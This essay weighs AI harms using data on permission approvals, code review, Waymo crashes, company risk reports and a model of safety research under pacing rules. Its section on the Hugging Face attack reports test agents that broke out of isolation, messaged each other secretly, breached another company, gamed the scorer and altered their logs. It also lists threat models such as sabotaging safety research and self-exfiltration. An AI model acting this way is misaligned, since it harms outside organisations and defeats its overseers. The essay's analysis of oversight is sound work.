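Growth in AI use is also easy to misjudge. In November 2025, the Census Bureau began asking whether firms used AI in any business function, rather than only to produce goods or services. The share of manufacturers reporting AI use jumped from about 5 to 12 percent, probably in large part because the question was broader. Under the new question, the share of all firms using AI stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed reports just over 21 percent for the second quarter of 2026.

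In surveys that kept the same question, Allen found that adoption by firms grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, and workers' use of generative AI grew by 31 percent in the year to November. If the number of tasks had grown by 31 percent, a 24 percent fall in harm per task would have been enough to keep total harm from rising. If it had grown by 68 percent, a 40 percent fall would have been enough.

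But existing users can also give AI more to do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set no limit on their AI spending. Between July 2025 and April 2026, average monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each developer opened rose only about 1.7 times.

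Use grew by a factor of 1.7 if we count finished changes, or 20 if we count spending on the computing that went into them. Finished changes are probably the wrong unit for harms such as deleting a database, which an agent can do at any step of its work. Spending isn't ideal either, because a newer model may cost more per step.

### How many errors people catch

People approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, and in a test by Anthropic, only 13.6 percent of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous one. The request came partway through a coding session, and approving it did nothing. The testers knew that they were being evaluated but not what for. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

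Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Keeping the testers as a backup would have added little, since they stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to recognize too.

Replacing the testers with the automated check cuts the uncaught share from 86 to 11 percent, about an eightfold fall. Anthropic also says that business customers who use the check produce about 25 percent more pull requests. If nothing else changed, these two changes together would reduce total harm to about a sixth of its former level.

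That is probably too optimistic. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was testing its own product. People may also leave an agent alone for longer and give it more authority once a program monitors it, which would make its errors more severe. Still, the experiment suggests that removing people from a checking process doesn't always weaken it, because their approval may have stopped very little.

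Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so the comparison could be different across all sessions. If, for example, the systems flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of automated ones, serious harm would be slightly more common with the automated check.

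Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3 percent of its individual permission requests. It may be sensible for them to focus their limited attention on plans, but Claude Code can still issue a bad command while following a good plan. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that experienced users approve actions less often but interrupt more often. The study also covers agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. In a sample of nearly a million actions, 73 percent seemed to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for complex ones, partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. Claude Code partly compensates by asking for clarification more than twice as often on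 the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Only 0.8 percent of the sampled actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is reassuring for any one action, but it comes to about 8,000 actions in the sample. These figures rely on Claude's own classification of the actions. The study also covers a single period, so it can't show whether human involvement is rising or falling.

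### A company that doubled its output

The company that He and colleagues studied is a rare case where we can compare the growth in work with the growth in errors. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked developers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. AI wrote about 90 percent of them.

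When a change causes trouble, developers can undo it with another pull request, called a revert. Reverts give a rough count of the errors that reviewers missed and someone later noticed. The table shows the study's estimates of how much AI had changed each developer's monthly output by April 2026. The estimates are based on changes in individual developers' output over time, so the figure for all pull requests differs from the raw 2.09.

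| Monthly output per developer | Compared with before AI |
|---|---|
| All pull requests | 1.8 times |
| New features | 2.1 times |
| Bug fixes | 2.6 times |
| Reverts | 1.4 times |
| Lines of code changed | 2.2 times |

By this measure, use grew faster than errors fell. Reverts per pull request fell by about 20 percent, but reverts per developer rose by about 40 percent. The number of active developers at the company also grew by about half, so total reverts probably a little more than doubled. However, pull requests were getting longer, and reverts per line of code fell by more than a third.

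The rise in bug fixes could mean that AI was introducing more bugs or that developers finally had time to fix old ones. He and colleagues checked what developers did in the week after merging an AI-written pull request (adding it to the program). The developers were more likely to open a bug fix, but also more likely to add a new feature, by about the same amount. They seem to have been doing more work in general, rather than repairing AI's mistakes.

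Meanwhile, people were checking more code in total but a smaller share of it. The share of pull requests that a colleague reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a colleague's written comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Because the company's total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, the number without any human review rose roughly ninefold, while the number with a written comment rose by about two thirds.

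A falling revert rate can hide a rise in uncaught errors, as an example with invented numbers shows.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty ones | 40 | 60 |
| Stopped in review | 20 | 15 |
| Noticed later and reverted | 10 | 14 |
| Still in the program | 10 | 31 |

In this example, AI makes fewer errors per pull request and the revert rate falls from 1 to 0.7 percent, but three times as many faults stay in the program. The opposite could have happened at the real company. Automated reviewers covered about 84 percent of its pull requests by the end, up from 19 percent, and may have caught faults that people would have missed. He and his colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they had no data on outages or other incidents, so they can't rule out a gradual one.

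The company was unusually favorable to AI, and other projects check code differently. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source software, 79 percent of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

The amount of checking may depend more on who writes the code than on whether AI helped. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that AI-assisted pull requests were typically reviewed about 8 percentage points less often than other pull requests. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people accounted for it. But reviewers' comments per line of code had roughly halved since early 2024, even on code without detectable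 AI use. People seem to be reading all code less closely, perhaps because there is much more of it.

### Driverless taxis

Driving has much better data, because companies must report crashes and researchers know roughly how often people crash. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives the total through September 2025 as just over 127 million, so more than half of the miles came in the nine months after that.

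Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published an earlier comparison with human drivers, covering the period up to October 2023. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the miles and crash rates.

| | Through October 2023 | Through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 7.14 million | 271.3 million |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 2.80 | 3.77 |
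| Injury crashes involving Waymo cars | About 3 | About 180 |
| Injury crashes expected from human drivers | About 20 | About 1,020 |

Waymo's use grew 38-fold while crashes involving its cars rose about sixtyfold, so its crash rate was higher in the later figures. The earlier figures include only three crashes, too few to tell a real increase in the rate from chance, and the cars were later driving in different places. Anyone counting only crashes involving Waymo cars would conclude that the technology was doing far more harm.

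But most of the passengers would presumably have traveled in a car with a human driver instead. If so, each additional million miles adds 0.67 injury crashes and prevents 3.77, a net reduction of 3.1. As use grew, Waymo's cars were involved in more injury crashes but prevented even more, without having to improve further, because they were already much safer than the drivers they replaced.

Waymo's service reduces injury crashes only if more than 18 percent of its miles replace human driving (0.67 divided by 3.77). Empty trips between passengers don't replace any, and neither do trips that passengers would otherwise have taken by train. Waymo says that overall driving would have to increase by more than 80 percent before its service could cause more crashes than it prevents, but that is the wrong test. If every Waymo trip replaced a walk, even a tiny increase in driving would add crashes.

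The threshold also rises if Waymo replaces safer-than-average drivers. If those drivers have half as many crashes per mile as average, perhaps because they are sober professionals, at least 36 percent of Waymo's miles must replace theirs. Waymo says it can't make that comparison because there are no suitable public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers. Even so, the share of its miles that replace human driving is probably well above the threshold.

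The software company is on the other side of the same threshold. Its reverts per pull request had fallen to about 80 percent of their earlier level, so total reverts would have fallen only if more than 80 percent of the pull requests had replaced existing work. But output had grown 1.8 times, so only about 56 percent of the pull requests would have existed without AI. The rest were new work, which may have been worth doing despite the additional reverts.

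Waymo did its own analysis, but it used publicly available crash reports and methods from peer-reviewed papers. It raised the human injury crash rate to account for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 percent fewer injury crashes to about 74 percent. In an independent analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the insurer-funded IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent below that of human drivers over about 50 million miles. IIHS included crashes without injuries, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

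Waymo's crashes also seem less severe. The company reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, which works out to about 3 instead of the expected 58. It doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven far enough for a reliable comparison. The results cover only city streets and combine every version of the software, so they can't show whether the latest version is safer than the previous one.

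### Why incident counts can't settle it

For most other uses of AI, the main public records are lists of incidents. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near misses involving AI, and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, tracks such cases in the news. These lists are useful for learning what can go wrong, but to tell whether AI is becoming safer, we would also need to know how much people use it and what share of incidents gets reported.

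When recorded incidents double, incidents per use may have risen or fallen. Suppose a database records 100 incidents one year and 200 the next. If use tripled, incidents per use fell by a third. If use grew by only 31 percent, as generative AI use among American workers did, incidents per use rose by about half. But if use grew by 31 percent and journalists also became twice as likely to report an incident, incidents per use fell by about a quarter.

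Press attention could easily change by that much. After a major incident, journalists may look for similar cases that they would have ignored a month earlier. Once AI failures become familiar, editors may lose interest in the smaller ones, so the count could fall while harm keeps growing. Many incidents never reach the press. If a bank wrongly rejects a loan application, for example, the applicant may not know that AI made the decision.

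Official reports have similar problems. IIHS examined 736 public-road crashes reported by operators of self-driving vehicles and estimated that only 22 percent were serious enough that a human driver would have had to report them to the police. Comparing all 736 with police records would therefore make the vehicles look more than four times as dangerous as they were. IIHS calculated a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies' mileage wasn't available. Cruise, another driverless-taxi company, had 50 of the more serious crashes and Zoox had 10, but IIHS couldn't tell which company's cars were safer without knowing how far they had driven.

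Incident lists also leave out the harm that AI prevents. A list could include all of the roughly 180 injury crashes involving Waymo's cars, but it wouldn't show that human drivers would probably have had many more over the same distance.

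## Which harms weigh most in judging frontier research

The harms many people fear most from frontier research are disasters that haven't happened yet, so incident lists can't include them. To judge that research, we have to weigh common harms we can count against rare ones whose chances we can only guess.

The table compares four kinds of harm. Misuse means a person deliberately causes harm with AI. Concentration of power means a small group uses AI to gain control over everyone else and keep it.

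| Harm | How likely | How large | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday errors | Certain, every day | Usually small | Often, but not injuries or deaths |
| Misuse | Fraud and hacking already happen; the chance of a mass killing is disputed | From one stolen password to millions of deaths | Stolen money, sometimes; a spreading virus, hardly |
| Loss of control | Small incidents have happened; the chance of a catastrophe is disputed | From one break-in to the death of everyone | Small incidents, mostly; a catastrophe, perhaps never |
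| Concentration of power | Disputed | A whole country or the world | With difficulty, since the people in power can prevent it |

These kinds of harm overlap. A model that is good at finding software flaws might break into a hospital's computers because a criminal told it to, or as a shortcut in an unrelated task. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) argues that policymakers have focused too much on Claude Mythos Preview as a tool for criminals, and should pay more attention to what such a model does by itself when it has a difficult goal and weak constraints.

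Concentration of power differs from loss of control because the AI may work exactly as its owner intends. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. If AI systems could do those jobs, a dictator would need fewer people's cooperation. Research that makes models more obedient reduces the risk of losing control of them, but it could also help the wrong person take power.

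### How rare disasters come to dominate

The usual way to compare harms of different sizes is to multiply the number of deaths in a disaster by its chance of happening. Suppose everyday AI errors kill 10,000 people a year. A disaster that would kill a billion people outweighs them if its yearly chance, p, satisfies

p × 1,000,000,000 > 10,000,

which means any chance above 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 10,000, the disaster costs 100,000 lives a year on average, ten times as many as the errors. At 1 in a million, it costs 1,000, a tenth as many.

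A decision about research depends on how much the research changes each harm. Suppose a better model would prevent 2,000 deaths a year but raise the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a billion people by 3 in a million. The added risk would cause an average of 3,000 deaths a year, so the model would do more harm than good, although nobody could detect such a small change in risk. But if the model also helped scientists stop pandemics, and so lowered the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a billion people by 5 in a million, it would save another 5,000 lives a year on average, and its benefits would outweigh the added risk.

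Harms that don't kill are harder to include, and their size depends heavily on how long they last. Suppose a small group uses AI to seize power and makes life 10 percent worse for a billion people. Over 50 years, that equals losing 5 billion years of life, or about 100 million deaths if each death costs 50 years. A 1 in 10,000 chance of such a takeover each year would be as bad as the 10,000 deaths from everyday errors. If people could remove the group after five years, the harm would be a tenth as large.

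### Objections to relying on guesses

The obvious objection is that the whole result depends on the yearly chance of an AI disaster, which nobody knows. AI's record so far is too short to estimate it from. People have used chatbots widely for about four years, and even if the yearly chance of disaster were 50 percent, we would have a 6 percent chance of getting through four years safely. To be 95 percent confident from the record alone that the yearly chance is below 1 in 100,000, we would need about 300,000 years without a disaster.

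A related worry is that small chances of huge disasters can justify almost anything. Opponents of a research project can imagine a way it might kill a billion people, and supporters can imagine a disaster it might prevent. Unless there is a reason to think one is likelier than the other, multiplying deaths by their probability doesn't help decide whether to go ahead. Critics also say that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI already harms, such as those who lose their jobs.

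These objections are good reasons to distrust any precise estimate, but not to treat the chance as zero. Anyone who ignores the disaster is assuming its yearly chance is well below 1 in 100,000, an assumption that also needs evidence.

Differences in values seem to explain less of the disagreement about existential risk from AI than one might expect. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests made about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. On this risk, optimists and pessimists rarely disagreed about current facts and mostly disagreed about what will happen and what causes what. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both find human extinction unacceptable, but they differ on how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

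The guests of one podcast don't represent everyone, and people may have reasons for their opinions that they don't give in an interview. But if the disagreement is mainly about forecasts, evidence could narrow it. The most useful evidence would probably come from smaller events that a disaster would have to start with, such as a model getting out of its test environment.

### What the companies put first

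Companies' assessments focus on rare disasters. A policy framework from Anthropic would have governments require tests for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. The company chose them because the harm could be severe and hard to reverse, and is plausible in the near term. Most everyday errors are neither severe nor hard to reverse. Concentration of power might be both, but it isn't one of the four dangers.

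Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its April report on Mythos Preview, is narrower still. It assesses whether the model might act on its own in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, and concentrates on the model's use within Anthropic. It excludes deliberate misuse and "honest mistakes". The threat description in a February report from Anthropic had included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations.

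The April report considers six ways the model could do harm. The model might do safety research badly on purpose, tamper with important experiments, hide weaknesses in the company's code, or corrupt the training data of later models. It might also copy itself to outside computers, or run on Anthropic's own computers without supervision. Each of these could make a catastrophe more likely, though none would be a catastrophe in itself.

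Anthropic estimates separately whether the model would attempt such an action and whether the attempt would succeed. This helps only if the two chances are independent. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of an attempt, a 1 in 100 chance that it succeeds and a 1 in 10 chance that success leads to disaster. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster. But if only an unusually cunning model would try, and half of its attempts would succeed, the chance of disaster would be 1 in 2,000.

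The company thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to have hidden goals that would lead it to cause harm deliberately. It thinks the model is more likely to damage a safeguard by pursuing a task too persistently.

Part of the reassurance is that people don't fully trust the model. In April, Anthropic's staff still checked its work in every critical part of their research, so deliberately bad work would probably not have misled them about an entire project. The report predicts that this protection will weaken as models become more reliable and people check them less.

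Anthropic's overall rating, "very low, but higher than for previous models", has no number, so it's hard to compare with everyday harm. If "very low" means a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills a billion people, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year, ten times that of everyday errors that kill 10,000 people a year. If it means 1 in 10 million, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, a hundredth of the toll from everyday errors.

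The rating also depends on what other companies do. Anthropic believes the risk from the whole industry would be very low if every developer had similar models and took similar precautions, but this is little comfort if some don't. Anthropic's comparison of its model to a mountain guide assumes that clients choose to climb, but Verma and Tkeshelashvili think most people are more like passengers on a plane they can't choose to avoid.

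Outsiders have sometimes found the companies' arguments too weak for their conclusions. In February, Anthropic judged that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this judgment. The risk might still have been very low.

### Misuse in the laboratory and online

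Biological weapons are the clearest case in which a rare misuse could outweigh all everyday harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) provides the best direct evidence on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. In its trial, researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt tasks related to making viruses, using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models.

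Only 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. In a combined analysis, the AI group was an estimated 1.4 times as likely as the internet group to succeed at a typical task. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI hindered people.

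These results are reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 models. But only about nine people finished the main tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also didn't measure how much newer models help, or how much any model helps a trained biologist. A small increase in the number of people able to make a weapon could matter a lot if one of them wanted to use it.

Models' hacking skills have advanced more clearly. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August because it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In September, the company classified Astra as its first model at that level. Models reach that level if they can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

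This rating describes what a model could do, so we can't infer from it how likely an attack is. Defenders can use the same skills to find and fix flaws first. People can also recover from most cyberattacks, but if an attack shuts down a hospital's computers, patients may die before they are restored.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance, hacking and biological misuse. With one exception, they didn't involve the company's most capable models. That may be because few people had access to those models, or because criminals can do what they want with cheaper ones. If the second explanation is right, slowing frontier AI progress would do little to reduce most current misuse.

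The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote with the backing of over 30 countries, covers a wider range of harms than the companies' reports do. It includes unreliable systems and effects on jobs as well as misuse and loss of control. The report finds that current systems lack the abilities needed for a catastrophic loss of control but are improving in relevant ways, and that experts disagree widely about the danger. It also notes that governments may choose the wrong measures if they act before the evidence is clear, but may act too late if they wait.

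### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No customer had asked for this, and the model most responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to its technical report, the company ran the models as agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. For the test, it also switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products, since these would have hidden what the models could do. The agents found a flaw in an internal service, used it to reach the internet, and then got into Hugging Face with login details that people had exposed there.

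METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. They attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, although they recognized that this was outside their assignment.

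The agents didn't need an attack to cheat, because within hours they had worked out how to produce answers that would pass the test. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read the records of what they had done and reject answers they had obtained dishonestly, so they kept looking for ways to fool it. Some also tried to alter those records.

The direct damage was limited. The agents obtained login details and some internal data from Hugging Face and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

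OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before the Hugging Face breach. In May, agents began leaving each other messages during training. On June 27, a security tool detected unusual activity, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After agents overloaded an internal service in early July, OpenAI found that they had taken control of it. The company fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests on July 7, and a day later the agents were on the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI didn't notice anything suspicious until July 19. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

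OpenAI thinks the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. If so, the uncaught share was higher in the laboratory than it would have been among customers. Tests without safeguards are useful because they show what a model can do if someone gets around the safeguards. But a company can switch off a model's refusals and still have another program monitor the model, and OpenAI now plans to do more of this monitoring.

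The agents behind the attack were trying to pass a test, not to take over the world, and they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Better tests with no impossible tasks would have removed much of the motive. But hundreds of agents organized themselves to do something they knew was off limits, and a company with some of the world's best engineers took days to notice. The attack makes it harder to argue that a model can do no serious harm before release, though it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

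The investigation also had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though they say such agents are often unreliable. They weren't there to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

Anthropic had similar problems on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. The first case happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August.

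Anthropic found three of the cases in a search of about 141,000 test records, or roughly one in every 47,000. That error rate would be very good for a customer-service agent, but it looks much worse when each error is a break-in. A company that tests faster models more often will have more break-ins unless it improves its precautions.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It later explained that it had made the change because it was more uncertain after the incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that models' abilities and tendencies will change suddenly as the models grow. The report covers three kinds of catastrophe, but *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that it doesn't cover misleading information or mass job losses.

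The August report also describes "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plans to release it, but according to Axios, its staff already used both models heavily for coding and other work. The company was less confident than before about how far its models could automate research, because its most concrete tests could no longer measure their improvement.

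METR reviewed the misalignment section that autumn. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. A reviewer working under those terms can find gaps in an argument but can't check whether the evidence behind it is complete.

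### Safety research that also improves AI

Some research meant to prevent these harms also makes AI more capable or easier to sell. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. This makes the first model more helpful and less likely to produce abuse or dangerous advice. RLHF also helped turn language models into popular products.

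Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argues that RLHF was a natural next step that companies would soon have taken anyway, and that simpler methods, such as training models to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well at the time. Safety researchers were also a small part of the field, so they probably caused only a small part of its progress. Holding RLHF back might have led people to underestimate what AI could do and then be surprised by a sudden jump. Having a basic method that worked also let researchers move on to harder problems, such as supervising models on tasks that people can't judge well.

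Critics reply that ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, set off a race between companies and attracted huge investments. A similar product from a rival might have come later. Suppose RLHF brought such a product forward by a year, but others would have developed the method six months later. Christiano and his colleagues would then be responsible for six months of acceleration. The critics have to show that those six months did more harm than RLHF prevented, and Christiano's defenders have to show the opposite.

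Christiano didn't claim that all work on RLHF was good or that it solved the main problem. Training a model to please whoever scores it can also teach it to fool the scorer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face show how far a model may go to get a good score, although a program scored them rather than a person.

It is also hard to know whether safety research has achieved anything that better models wouldn't have brought anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave dozens of models a general capability score based on many ordinary tests, then checked how closely results on each safety test followed that score. Several followed it very closely, including some tests of truthfulness and moral judgment. Others, such as tests of resistance to manipulated requests, had little connection with it. On tests of dangerous knowledge, safety scores tended to fall as models became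 more capable.

This supports part of the case for faster progress, because it suggests some kinds of safety improve along with capability. It also lets a company present ordinary progress as safety progress. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers work on problems that greater capability doesn't solve by itself.

A correlation between capability and safety scores across models doesn't show that capability causes the improvement in safety. The companies that build the best models also have the most money for safety training, which could explain the correlation. A safety test whose scores rise with capability may still measure something important. For example, a medical model that knows more medicine gives less dangerous advice, even if improving its knowledge isn't considered safety research.

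Mythos Preview roughly fits these findings, since it made fewer false claims about its own work than its predecessor but was more dangerous without its refusal training. According to Anthropic's April report, its models have improved at safety research tasks in much the same way as at other tasks. More capable models can therefore help with safety research if they do the work honestly.

### Whether to work at a frontier company

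Someone who wants to reduce these dangers may be offered a job at a company that helps create them. The frontier companies have the newest models, a lot of computing power and records that outsiders never see. A safety method developed there can be in use within weeks. Employees can also argue against a risky decision before the company makes it, or warn the public afterward.

One argument against joining an AI company is that safety work could speed the company up, as RLHF may have done. A respected researcher may also make the company look more careful than it is. Her judgment may change too, because she will spend her days with people who believe in the company and may own shares in it. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The day before, a public statement had criticized the risks the company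 takes. That statement now has over 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates.

Her decision also depends on who else would take the job and what else she could do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety work in a job saves 800 lives on average by lowering the chance of a catastrophe, but the job also speeds up the company, which causes 400 deaths on average. If nobody else would do the job, taking it saves 400 lives. If someone else would speed up the company just as much but do only three quarters of the safety work, taking it saves 200. In that second case, if she could save 300 by testing models for an independent group, she should do that instead, even though the company job is also worth doing.

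She can't know these numbers, but the example shows which facts to look for. A job that mainly makes models more capable is hard to justify on safety grounds unless it leads to something else. A job in monitoring or incident response is easier to justify, since somebody at OpenAI had to decide in June whether to stop a test. She should also ask whether people in that job have the authority to stop a test.

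Working outside a company doesn't make someone fully independent. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but OpenAI decided which records the researchers could see and could remove confidential information from their report. The researchers also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They admit this affected some of their choices in writing the report, though they stand by their conclusions. Employees see more but may be less free to talk about it, so a company with good people inside still needs outsiders who don't depend on it.

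## How much safety extra time buys

Slowing AI progress adds months in which existing AI systems could cause a catastrophe. It makes people safer only if research in those months reduces later risk by more than the delay adds. Much of the dispute between supporters of speed and supporters of pacing therefore depends on how much safety research can reduce risk in a given time.

One rule Gan tests in his model limits capability research to 7.7 percent of a company's computing power and reserves 25 percent for safety research. Development that would have taken 18 months then takes 30. The table shows the chance of catastrophe under this rule for different levels of safety productivity, where 1 is Gan's central value. Without the rule, the chance is 75 percent in every row.

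| Safety productivity | Chance of catastrophe under the rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 1.5 | 7% |

If safety research achieves nothing, the rule does harm, because people spend longer with each dangerous model and learn nothing in the extra time. At the central value for the effectiveness of safety research, the rule removes most of the danger.

### How research lowers the hazard in Gan's model

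In the model, a company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Capability research produces stronger AI systems, which speed up later research. By the end of the period, the same amount of computing power advances capability ten times as fast as it did at the start.

Safety research builds up knowledge, which Gan calls S. The hazard in any month is

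(state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S).

Adding about 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard. In the main version, knowledge never loses its value, so a month of research lowers the hazard from every later model.

In the AI Futures Project's worked example, an 18-month sprint at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The group guessed that if independent assessors enforced a cap on each company's risk, the chance would fall to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. It offered both figures "for the sake of example", and nobody has measured either.

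Gan works backward from the 40 percent to estimate safety productivity. He assumes that the assessors' regime does as much good as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual rate and computing power held constant. The summed hazard must then fall from 1.386 to 0.511, which requires each month of research to remove about 8.3 percent of all later hazard. After 12 months, about 36 percent of the original hazard (0.493) remains, and the pause itself adds 0.018.

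### Why the last model needs 17 months of research

Gan asks whether a government could promise both a cap on the monthly hazard and a limit on delay. He sets the cap at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 0.016 each. He allows 12 months of delay, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up, so development can take up to 30 months.

Without any safety knowledge, the last model in the period would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap. Reducing it to the cap would take about 5.8 halvings.

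How long this takes depends on how fast the company learns. In the model, half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated computing power, because researchers also learn from watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the computing power spent on safety. Raising safety research from 5 to 100 percent of the total is a 20-fold increase, but it makes learning only about 2.74 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × √20). At that speed, the hazard halves every 2.9 months, and 5.8 halvings take about 17 months.

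That would fit within 30 months if productivity were at its central value. Below 57% of that value, the research alone would take more than 30 months, and no rule would allow both promises to be kept.

The 17 months also leave no computing power for building better models, so a workable plan needs more time or more productive research. In Gan's plan, the company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research. By then its computing power has grown so much that it needs only one eighth of it to follow its original path, and it can keep using the rest for safety. The plan works if research productivity is at least 0.69 times the central value. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent.

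Customers would lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have received over five years, but they would receive nothing for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is small because computing power grows so fast that most of the value comes near the end of that period.

Better evidence about productivity would reduce the loss to customers. A government that could rule out productivity below the central value could choose a plan with only 7.5 months of pure safety research, under which customers would lose 4.1 percent of five-year value. The chance of catastrophe at the central value would again be about 8 percent.

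The cap alone guarantees much less than this. If the hazard stayed at the cap for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be about 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed. A cap can also be harmful if research is very unproductive. At a quarter of the central productivity, companies would fall up to 52 months behind schedule to stay under the cap, and the chance of catastrophe would be 20 percentage points higher than at full speed, because the monthly hazard, though low, would last for many more months.

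### What happens if the assumptions are wrong

These results depend heavily on the guess of 40 percent. If the AI Futures Project had guessed 60 percent, Gan's method would imply that a month of research removes only about 3.6 percent of later hazard. Even a company that did only safety research would then need about 31 months to bring the last model under the same cap, which is too long.

Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger were 5 to 10 percent, lower than the 75 percent used here. If the danger is lower and the government tightens the cap in proportion, the company still needs the same number of halvings, but a year of delay prevents fewer deaths.

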